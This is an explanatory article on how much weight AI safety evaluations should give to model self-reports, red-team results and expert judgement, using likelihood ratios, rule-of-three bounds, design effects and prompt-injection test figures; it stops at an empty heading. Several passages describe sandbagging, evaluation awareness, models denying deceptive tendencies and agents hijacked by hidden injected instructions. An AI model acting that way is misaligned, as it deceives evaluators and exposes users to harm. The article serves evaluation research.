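# How much weight to give AI models' self-assessments and red-team findings in safety evaluations

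## What it means to weigh evidence about an AI model's safety

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a systematic attempt to find out whether the model can cause serious harm and whether it tends to. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write software and operate other programs. The companies that build these models publish evaluation results when they release a new one, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests. The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Some developers present the results as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

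Evaluators cannot determine whether a model is safe by looking inside it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, notes that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and that nobody can yet offer robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Evaluators therefore work from indirect evidence, much of it from three sources.

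One source of evidence about a model's safety is the model itself. A self-report is any statement by a model about its own knowledge, abilities, past actions, aims or future conduct, such as telling an evaluator who asks that it would not deceive its users. A second source is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully or to break its safeguards. Testers might spend two weeks trying to extract instructions for a nerve agent, without success. The third is expert judgement, as when a specialist in biological weapons reads the test results, questions the model for an afternoon and rates the risk "low".

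All of this is reassuring, but it could also be true of a dangerous model. The developer may have trained the model to deny deceptive intentions regardless of how it behaves. The testers may have stopped one prompt before finding an attack that works. The specialist's sense of what models can do may come from systems a year older than this one.

It is more useful to ask how far a particular result should change a reasonable person's belief, and in which direction, than to ask whether self-reports or red teams can be trusted. A yes or no answer to the second question discards information. An evaluator who decides never to trust self-reports will ignore confessions as well as denials, and one who decides to trust red teams will end the enquiry after two unsuccessful weeks of red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that the issue is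 which propositions a safety test can establish, because the question of whether such tests "work" has no general answer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took the same approach when they examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false.

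### Prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds

Probability theory has an exact form for this question, and doctors use it every day to interpret diagnostic tests. It has three parts.

The prior is the probability someone assigns to a proposition before seeing new evidence. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of glaucoma. About 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have the most common form, so a patient of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there has a 2.5% probability of having it before anyone takes a history. The arithmetic is simpler with odds, which are the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25.

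The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. For AI safety, it is the probability of the observed result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. A ratio of 10 means that unsafe models give this result ten times as often as safe ones. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the model is unsafe, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

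The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence has come in, and Bayes' theorem gives them by a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The following example uses invented rates throughout. Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful tendency, say a tendency to deceive users when deception would help it finish a task. The evaluator asks the model directly. Suppose further that models with the tendency deny it 90% of the time, and that models without it deny it 99% of the time, the other 1% being false confessions. Among 1,000 such models the answers would fall out like this:

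| | Denies the tendency | Admits the tendency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tendency | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Total | 972 | 28 | 1,000 |

If the model denies the tendency, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.91 gives 0.227, which is a probability of about 18.5%. This matches the table, where 180 of the 972 models that deny the tendency have it. The denial therefore lowers the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 18.5%, which is hardly enough to change any decision. If the model admits the tendency, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.01, or 10. The odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to about 71%, because 20 of the 28 models that admit the tendency have it.

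The model's answer to this question is therefore weak evidence if it is "no" and strong evidence if it is "yes". Almost every model denies the tendency, so the evaluator already expects a denial, and an expected answer cannot shift belief very much. Averaged over the 972 denials and the 28 admissions, the evaluator's belief stays at its initial 20%, because the few large rises after admissions balance the many small falls after denials.

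A denial is weak evidence because unsafe models also deny the tendency 90% of the time. Even if every safe model denied it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.90 and the probability that the model is unsafe would still be 18.4%. An admission is strong evidence only if safe models almost never confess to something they do not do, and the evaluator needs a reason to believe that. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, so a safe model might say yes to a leading question. If 5% of safe models confessed falsely instead of 1%, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 and raise the probability to 33%. At 10%, it would provide no information. The true rates can only be found by measurement, which is why the bias that researchers have measured in models' self-reports matters so much.

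The prior matters too, and it is much harder to estimate for AI models than for glaucoma. Bengio and colleagues record that some experts find it implausible that AI systems will ever escape human control, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Two evaluators who start at 2% and 50% would move to about 17% and 91% after the same admission. They still disagree, but their odds have risen by the same factor, so they can see that they disagree about the prior and not about the strength of the evidence. Separating these two disputes is one of the main attractions of the method.

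Some people who have assigned likelihood ratios to real safety evidence doubt that the numbers are useful. Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish point estimates because, they said, the assignments were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were over whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. They used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who did this work valued the close scrutiny it required but could not use its outputs directly. This is a fair objection to false precision, but likelihood ratios are still worth considering because a rough bound is often enough. If an evaluator can give no reason why an unsafe model would deny an unsafe tendency noticeably less often than a safe one, they should not treat the denial as reassurance, whatever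 the exact figures are.

### Errors in two directions

A source gives a false negative when it fails to report a harmful behaviour that occurred, and a false positive when it reports one that did not. In the invented example, the self-report has a false negative rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

Red teams also make both errors. They produce a false negative when they miss a weakness that a more patient attacker would find. They produce a false positive when the judge (the person, program or model that classifies outputs as harmful or not) marks instructions as dangerous when they would not work. A false negative can give millions of people access to a dangerous model, whereas a false positive typically leads to some delay and retraining for the developer.

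Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. For a result that reports harm, the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For a result that reports none, it is the false negative rate divided by the true negative rate. Overall accuracy can make self-reports look more informative than they are. The self-reports in the table are right for 812 of 1,000 models, or 81%. But if every model answered "no" to every question about its conduct, the self-reports would still be right for 80% of them, because 80% of the models in the example are safe.

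### Calibration and discrimination

Experts often give their opinions as probabilities, and models increasingly do too. These probabilities can have poor discrimination or poor calibration, which are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well a source's scores separate unsafe models or actions from safe ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

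In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out that a medical risk score can separate high-risk from low-risk patients well and still be far too high for every patient. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example of the opposite error, in which a score puts a high-risk patient at 7% and a low-risk patient at 1% when the true figures are 70% and 10%. The ranking and the sevenfold ratio are both right, but acting on the 7% would be a terrible mistake.

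An expert on AI risk could err in this way, correctly judging that one model is more dangerous than another but giving probabilities that are all ten times too low. Those estimates would help evaluators decide which model to test harder, but would be a poor guide to whether either is safe enough to release. Conversely, in the invented population above, a forecaster who gave every model a 20% chance of having the harmful tendency would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one model from another.

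Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. If an expert's estimates are too low by a steady factor, other people can learn the factor and correct for it, but no correction can extract information from a source that gives safe and unsafe models the same score. Corrections do have to be kept up to date, especially for AI models, which change much faster than patient populations. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a risk score developed where a disease is common may overstate the risk where it is rarer, and that patient populations change over time.

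### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, the study of how well tests capture what they are supposed to capture, a source is reliable if it gives the same answer when the measurement is repeated. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is that people can believe the source. A score is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges of other models' output, explains the distinction between reliability and validity, and a related one between random errors, which scatter around the truth, and systematic errors, which lean to one side of it. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

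Unreliable measurement limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states psychologists' rule that the correlation between a measure and the thing it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can reach an observed correlation of at most about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome. The rule sets only an upper limit, so a highly reliable measure can still have low validity.

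If a developer trains a model to answer every question about deception with the same firm denial, an evaluator who asks a hundred times will get a hundred denials, so the self-report is perfectly repeatable. But if the same training would produce the same denials in a model that deceives people daily, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the evaluator has learned nothing about whether this model deceives people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a similar problem with automated judges, in which language models graded essays consistently but wrongly, each with its own bias.

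So repeated answers do not add up the way independent pieces of evidence would. With the invented rates above, ten independent denials would multiply the odds by 0.91 ten times and lower the probability from 20% to about 9%. But suppose the 90% describes a fixed habit, so that nine unsafe models in ten always deny and the tenth always confesses. If safe models are just as consistent, denials after the first add no information, and the probability stays at 18.5%.

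### When a model can recognise the test

To use real numbers in any of these calculations, researchers need to know how often a source is wrong. They usually measure this by testing the source on models whose condition they already know. This assumes that the error rates will be the same outside the test, but a language model, unlike a thermometer, may behave differently while it is being tested.

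Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell a test from real use and its propensity to consider the question and act on the answer. Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that the simulation has no real consequences.

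Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model might do it to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. For example, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a set-up in which a model is told in its instructions that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. An evaluator who sees only the low score may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

Both can weaken a strong result without anyone noticing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a red-team procedure elicits deception from 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. A clean result, meaning that testers observed no harmful behaviour, then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and lowers a 20% prior probability that the model is unsafe to about 6%. Now suppose that newer unsafe models often recognise the procedure and behave well during it, so that it catches only 30% of them. The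 ratio for a clean result becomes 0.70 / 0.80, and the probability falls only to about 18%. An evaluator still using the old error rates would report a risk of 6% when the evidence supports 18%. Even if models behave no differently during testing, a clean result has formal limits, which become severe when the harm is rare.

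## What a red-team result can prove in theory

Suppose that testers send a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely cited AdvBench collection, and it refuses every one. Kaur, who works in the research group of a security company, calculated how much such a result should change our beliefs about the model. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so anyone can check the main figures with a calculator. They are correct, but they depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured, and one of the headline findings is easy to misread.

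### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a prompt produces a harmful answer. Each prompt has probability p_u of producing one if the model is unsafe, and a lower probability p_s, which need not be zero, if it is safe. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm.

A single prompt passes without harm with probability 1 − p_u if the model is unsafe. If the n prompts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances for the others, all of them pass with probability (1 − p_u)^n. The same reasoning gives (1 − p_s)^n for a safe model. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

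likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

For 520 prompts the results are as follows, with the 20% prior from the earlier examples:

| | Harm rate 1% if unsafe, 0.5% if safe | Harm rate 0.1% if unsafe, 0.05% if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unsafe model passes every prompt | 0.5% | 59% |
| Chance that a safe model passes every prompt | 7.4% | 77% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.073 | 0.77 |
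| A 20% prior becomes | 1.8% | 16% |

The same result of zero harmful answers is strong evidence of safety at the higher harm rates and almost none at the lower ones. At the higher rates, an unsafe model would produce 5.2 harmful answers on average and a safe one 2.6, so zero is unlikely for both but much less likely for the unsafe model. At the lower rates, the averages are 0.52 and 0.26, and zero is the most likely result for both. For small rates, the probability of zero for the unsafe model divided by that for the safe model is close to e^(−d), where d is the difference between the two averages.

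The strong result is also hard to obtain. Even the safe model would pass all 520 prompts only 7% of the time, because it still gives a harmful answer to one request in 200. If "safe" instead meant never giving a harmful answer, the two ratios would be 0.005 and 0.59, so an evaluator who quotes a likelihood ratio has to state the rates of harmful answers assumed for both the safe and the unsafe model.

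### The rule of three

An evaluator who does not want to commit to two rates can ask how high the harm rate could be before a clean result became very surprising. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained how to calculate this to surgeons, who often report a series of operations without a disaster. If the risk is p, the probability that n operations all pass without the disaster is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30. This approximation is the "rule of three", which Eypasch and colleagues took from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through a damaged blood vessel. The upper 95% limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in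 100, depending on the series.

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174 requests. A developer can calculate this from numbers it already has, without assuming any harm rate. But the claim is modest, because a model at the limit would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million such requests.

An upper limit is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging, which had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients. A doctor who expected a similar risk from the new agent, and was 95% sure beforehand that it was below 0.75%, would be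 95% sure after seeing the data that it was below 0.11%. Both calculations use the same data, so the sixteenfold difference comes from the doctor's prior belief. An evaluator of a new kind of AI harm may have no comparable record on which to base a prior.

### One observed harm

Kaur claims in the abstract that, above a certain harm rate, a test that finds no failures is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a test with no failures provides 3.8 bits of evidence, 1.4 times the 2.8 bits from a single reproduced failure.

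Most readers will picture these two results pulling in opposite directions, but at this harm rate both are evidence that the model is safe. The likelihood ratio for exactly one harm in n prompts is:

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, because p_u is twice p_s. The other 519 prompts, which passed, divide those odds by almost 14. Together, they multiply the odds by 0.146, which lowers a 20% prior to about 3.5%. An unsafe model should have produced about five harmful answers, so a single one suggests the safer model. Four or more would point towards the unsafe model.

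At an assumed harm rate of 0.1%, one harm in 520 counts against the model, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 that raises a 20% prior to 28%. At about 0.27%, one harm is not evidence either way, and above that rate it counts in the model's favor. No harms in 520 is stronger evidence than one harm at any assumed rate above 0.13%. A result with no harms therefore outweighs a harm that counts against the model only when the assumed rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur mentions the change of direction in the body of the paper but not in the abstract.

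If a model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent in one of 520 answers, the other 519 answers shouldn't reassure anyone. For harms that are intolerable even once, the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, and one confirmed example nearly settles it. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for this question as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports the output from a model that cannot produce it. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100. This is a maximum, since it assumes that the procedure always finds the output in a model that can produce it.

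Kaur also states that a clean result has a ratio of about 1 on this question, however many prompts the testers try. That is true only while the number of prompts multiplied by the harm rate is small. If a capable model would produce the output in 1% of attempts, 520 clean attempts have a ratio of 0.005, which is strong evidence that the tested model is not capable.

### Adaptive testing and the unit of trial

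Skilled red-teamers adapt each prompt to the model's last answer rather than working through a fixed list. A campaign is a series of such attempts towards one goal. The formula still applies to campaigns, but two detection rates replace the two harm rates. Let q_u be the probability that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q_s the probability that it elicits harm from a safe one. After n independent campaigns without success, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q_u) / (1 − q_s)]^n.

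Kaur's illustrative figures show why a high attack success rate proves little by itself. All three procedures below succeed against 90% of unsafe models:

| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Ratio after one failed campaign | Ratio after five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

A failed campaign in the top row gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at a harm rate of 0.1%. Measured in bits, that is slightly more than five times the evidence from a failed campaign in the middle row. A caption in Kaur's paper wrongly claims a hundredfold difference. When a campaign succeeds, the likelihood ratio is q_u / q_s, which is 9 in the top row, 1.06 in the middle row and exactly 1 in the last.

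Testers can easily report an 85% attack success rate against a safe model if the judge counts harmless answers as harmful, or if the requests are not really dangerous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request has not done anything unsafe, but its answer raises the attack success rate.

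In adaptive testing, each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last answer, as a single trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks confusing prompts with trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

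Five failed campaigns of 100 prompts each, counted as five trials, give an exact upper limit of 45% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. If the 500 prompts were mistaken for independent trials, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.6%. In the earlier example, the two weeks of unsuccessful testing for nerve agent instructions count as a single trial if one team worked continuously, and the limit is then 95%. Bringing it below 5% would take 59 independent failed campaigns. Few developers could run that many, so evaluators who use expert red-teaming cannot rely on repetition and need to know how well the campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones.

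### Positive controls

To estimate q_u, testers have to run the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe, called a positive control. If the procedure elicits the harmful behaviour from the control in 9 campaigns out of 10, the estimate of q_u is 90%. If it never does, a clean result on the new model is not evidence of safety, because the testers would have got the same result from a dangerous one. Developers can make a control by training a model to have a known flaw. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the flaw.

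A negative control, a model known to be safe, serves the same purpose for q_s. Drug companies use both controls when they test whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. The standard trial includes a positive control and a placebo, and must be large enough to exclude an effect of more than 10 milliseconds on the QT interval of the heartbeat (Darpo 2010, *The thorough QT/QTc study*).

The size requirement matters because a test can detect the control and still be too small to detect anything subtler. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio that included physiological measurements, found no effect, and its positive controls passed. The researchers then calculated the statistical power of 30 trials per person and discovered that the analysis could not have detected an effect of any plausible size in an individual. The equivalent mistake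 in red-teaming would be to use a control that gives harmful answers to half of all requests and conclude that the same test would catch a model that does so once in a thousand.

A detection rate from a few control runs is also uncertain. If nine of ten campaigns succeed, the 95% confidence interval for q_u extends down to about 56%. With q_u at 56% and q_s at 10%, a failed campaign would have a ratio of 0.49, compared with 0.11 if q_u were the observed 90%. Evaluation awareness can also bias the estimate, because q_u measured on the control is too high if the new model recognises tests and the control does not.

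### Correlated prompts

Even in a fixed list, prompts are rarely independent. Authors of benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) often write a few templates and then vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would provide about the same information.

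Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is 520 / 3.4, or about 153. At a harm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.073 to about 0.46, so a 20% prior falls to about 10% instead of 1.8%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the formula is only an approximation, but clustering also weakens a clean result under more exact methods.

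A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. In studies that randomise groups of people, most correlations are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but researchers have measured higher ones in language models' answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. On *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, the correlation averaged about 0.9 and the design effect was about 40. Neither is a safety test, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which is safety-related, reports that counting every paraphrase and repeated answer as independent would have inflated the sample size of one of its measurements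 more than a hundredfold.

Readers cannot always make the correction from published figures. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

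### How much evidence is enough

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L. Since posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the condition becomes:

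largest acceptable likelihood ratio = 1 / (L × prior odds)

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. An evaluator who starts with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%. Starting at 20% requires a ratio of 0.04 and 639 prompts, and starting at 2% requires a ratio of 0.49 and 142 prompts. The 520 prompts of AdvBench would therefore be enough only for the evaluator who starts at 2%. The derivation can't show which prior is right or how bad each mistake would be, and it leaves out intermediate options such as releasing the model to a few customers.

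Kaur turns the same formula into a "claims ladder", which lists the number of independent clean prompts a developer needs before making each claim. The harm rates are those of an unsafe model, and a safe one has half the rate:

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated limit, with 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
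| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim at a rate of 1%, the first two claims at 0.1%, and only the upper limit at lower rates.

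Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one red-team result can shift the odds that a model is unsafe, given a testing budget. There is one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. A test that finds no harmful responses reaches the ceiling for safety, and rescoring the same results cannot raise it. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when an unsafe model would produce the harm on fewer than about 0.0014% of prompts. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. But where a harm may be that rare, adding more prompts is a waste of money, and the developer would do better with a procedure that separates safe and unsafe models more sharply, or with a different kind of evidence.

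Evaluation awareness can lower the ceiling much further. If half of unsafe models recognise the test and behave well throughout, at least half will pass however many prompts the testers send, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.5. If the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 20%, even a million prompts without a failure would leave it above 11%. Kaur thinks the most important open question about these limits is whether adaptive testing can do better when harm is rare.

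### When two attack success rates are comparable

Developers also use red-teaming to claim that a new model is safer than an old one. Showing this takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. According to Kaur's simulations, if the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the difference only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

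Using more prompts does not make two attack success rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability, which testers have to define before they can compare it with another. The definition must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, what the attackers can do, and how several attempts at one goal combine into a single verdict. Two rates are then comparable if they meet the conditions of conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities are meaningful to compare. A two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another would not meet this condition. Measurement validity requires that the observed rates are sound measurements of the underlying probabilities.

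Their main example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two ways to attack Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, which varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, and 0.31 for an established method, which adds a string of characters to the request. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request (8 samples from each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising answer, while the established method had one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the new method could have scored higher without being any better per attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate of a single attempt stayed around 0.2 under almost all settings, which means that much of the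 apparent advantage came from the extra attempts.

Validity can fail even when the definitions match, because judges make mistakes. If α is the true probability of success, the rate that testers should expect to observe is:

expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, each giving harmful answers half the time (α = 0.5), and a judge that is right about 80% of answers from each. The judge could still flag 60% of answers from the first system and 46% from the second if, for example, its TPR and FPR were 90% and 30% on the first, and 76% and 16% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is clearly safer, when only the judge's errors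 differ. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each system and each method of attack.

The same formula shows how a judge can make evidence about rare harms unreliable. If the true harm rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about ten in eleven flags will be false alarms. A judge that misses harmful answers makes the harm rate look too low. If it catches only half of them and makes no false alarms, an unsafe model with a true harm rate of 1% appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and the likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts weakens from 0.073 to 0.27.

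### What the theory cannot supply

All of these calculations require a harm rate as an input. Kaur took the 1% figure from sparse published estimates and describes such choices as "defensible rather than authoritative". A better estimate is hard to get because the rate also depends on the requests, the attacker's skill, the judge and the model's settings. Rare harms add another difficulty, because measuring a rate of one in 100,000 takes about as many trials as getting an informative clean result. Evaluators can instead set p_u at the highest rate they are willing to tolerate, which makes it a policy decision, but a clean result then provides little information about models whose harm rate is just below that level.

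The detection rate on safe models, q_s, is even harder to find, since it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q_s when the true value is unknown. This is cautious for a clean result, because a higher q_s makes the result weaker evidence of safety. But a higher q_s also makes an alarm weaker evidence of danger, so an evaluator who uses the same limit to interpret a successful attack would underestimate the danger. In a medical example from Winkler and colleagues, a newborn girl was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was about 2% using the rule-of-three upper limit as the false positive rate, and about 5% using their best estimate of that rate.

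No formula can connect the test prompts to real use, either. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to every request in a certain style and to no others. If the style is missing from the test but makes up 5% of real requests, the model will pass a test of any length and then give harmful answers to one real request in 20. This is a realistic worry, because published attacks have succeeded by putting a request into the past tense, another language or a code. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Some difference is expected, because most of those users were not attacking the model, and attacks ought to look different from ordinary conversation. A fair comparison would need a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and considers building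 one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

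## What adversarial tests find when the conditions are varied

Testers have recently varied the number of attempts, the attackers' skill, the judge and the choice of test. Changing just one of these can move an attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

Some of the most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Many of the tests in this one concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an email or other material that the model will read while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the model obeys the instruction.

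### One attempt or two hundred

In one test, Claude models operated a computer through its screen while Shade, an automated attack program from the security company Gray Swan, tried to hijack them. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. The results below are for models without Anthropic's extra safeguards and with "thinking" on, which means they reason in writing before they act. Opus 4.7 is the predecessor of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 is an earlier model, and Mythos Preview is a more capable one. The last column gives the share of cases in which at least one attack would have succeeded if every attempt at every case had the same, independent chance of success.

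| Model | Success rate of one attempt | Cases that failed within 200 attempts | Expected from equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) | almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | almost 100% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.46% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 60% |

Opus 4.8 withstood all 200 attempts in seven of the 14 cases, so its weakness must be concentrated in the other seven. If every attempt had a 7.14% chance of success, all 200 would fail in only about one of every 2.7 million sets of 200 attempts (0.9286^200). The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of successes in 2,800 attempts (14 cases with 200 attempts each). If Anthropic calculated them that way, Shade succeeded 200 times against Opus 4.8, or in about 14% of its attempts at the seven weak cases, and 13 times against Opus 4.7, all in the same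 case.

The concentration could also arise because Shade refines its attacks as it goes. Once it finds something that works in a case, it may succeed there repeatedly, so the seven cases may be the ones where it happened to find a working attack early. But when Anthropic repeated the test with safeguards switched on, it attributed the change in the number of failed cases to a single additional case. This suggests that the same seven failed again, which would be surprising if they had first failed by chance, unless Shade reused its earlier attacks.

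Evaluators cannot calculate a model's 200-attempt rate from its one-attempt rate. Sonnet 4.6 looks weaker than Opus 4.8 on one attempt but slightly stronger on 200. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are almost level on one attempt but differ threefold on 200.

These differences rest on very few cases. The exact 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 14 is 23% to 77%. Even that interval assumes the cases are a random sample of the situations that matter, but the test's designers chose them.

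The safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of cases in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded rose from 50% to 57.1%. Anthropic explains in a footnote that one case had gone from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1, which was enough to produce the whole increase. Anthropic rightly describes the increase as not statistically significant.

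The same case shows how much a long run of failed attempts should change an observer's estimate. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would all fail 37% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a weakness of that size, and otherwise no weakness, should have lowered their estimate only to about 8% after the 200 failures. But those failures would have practically ruled out a weakness that let through 5% of attempts.

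### Stronger attackers

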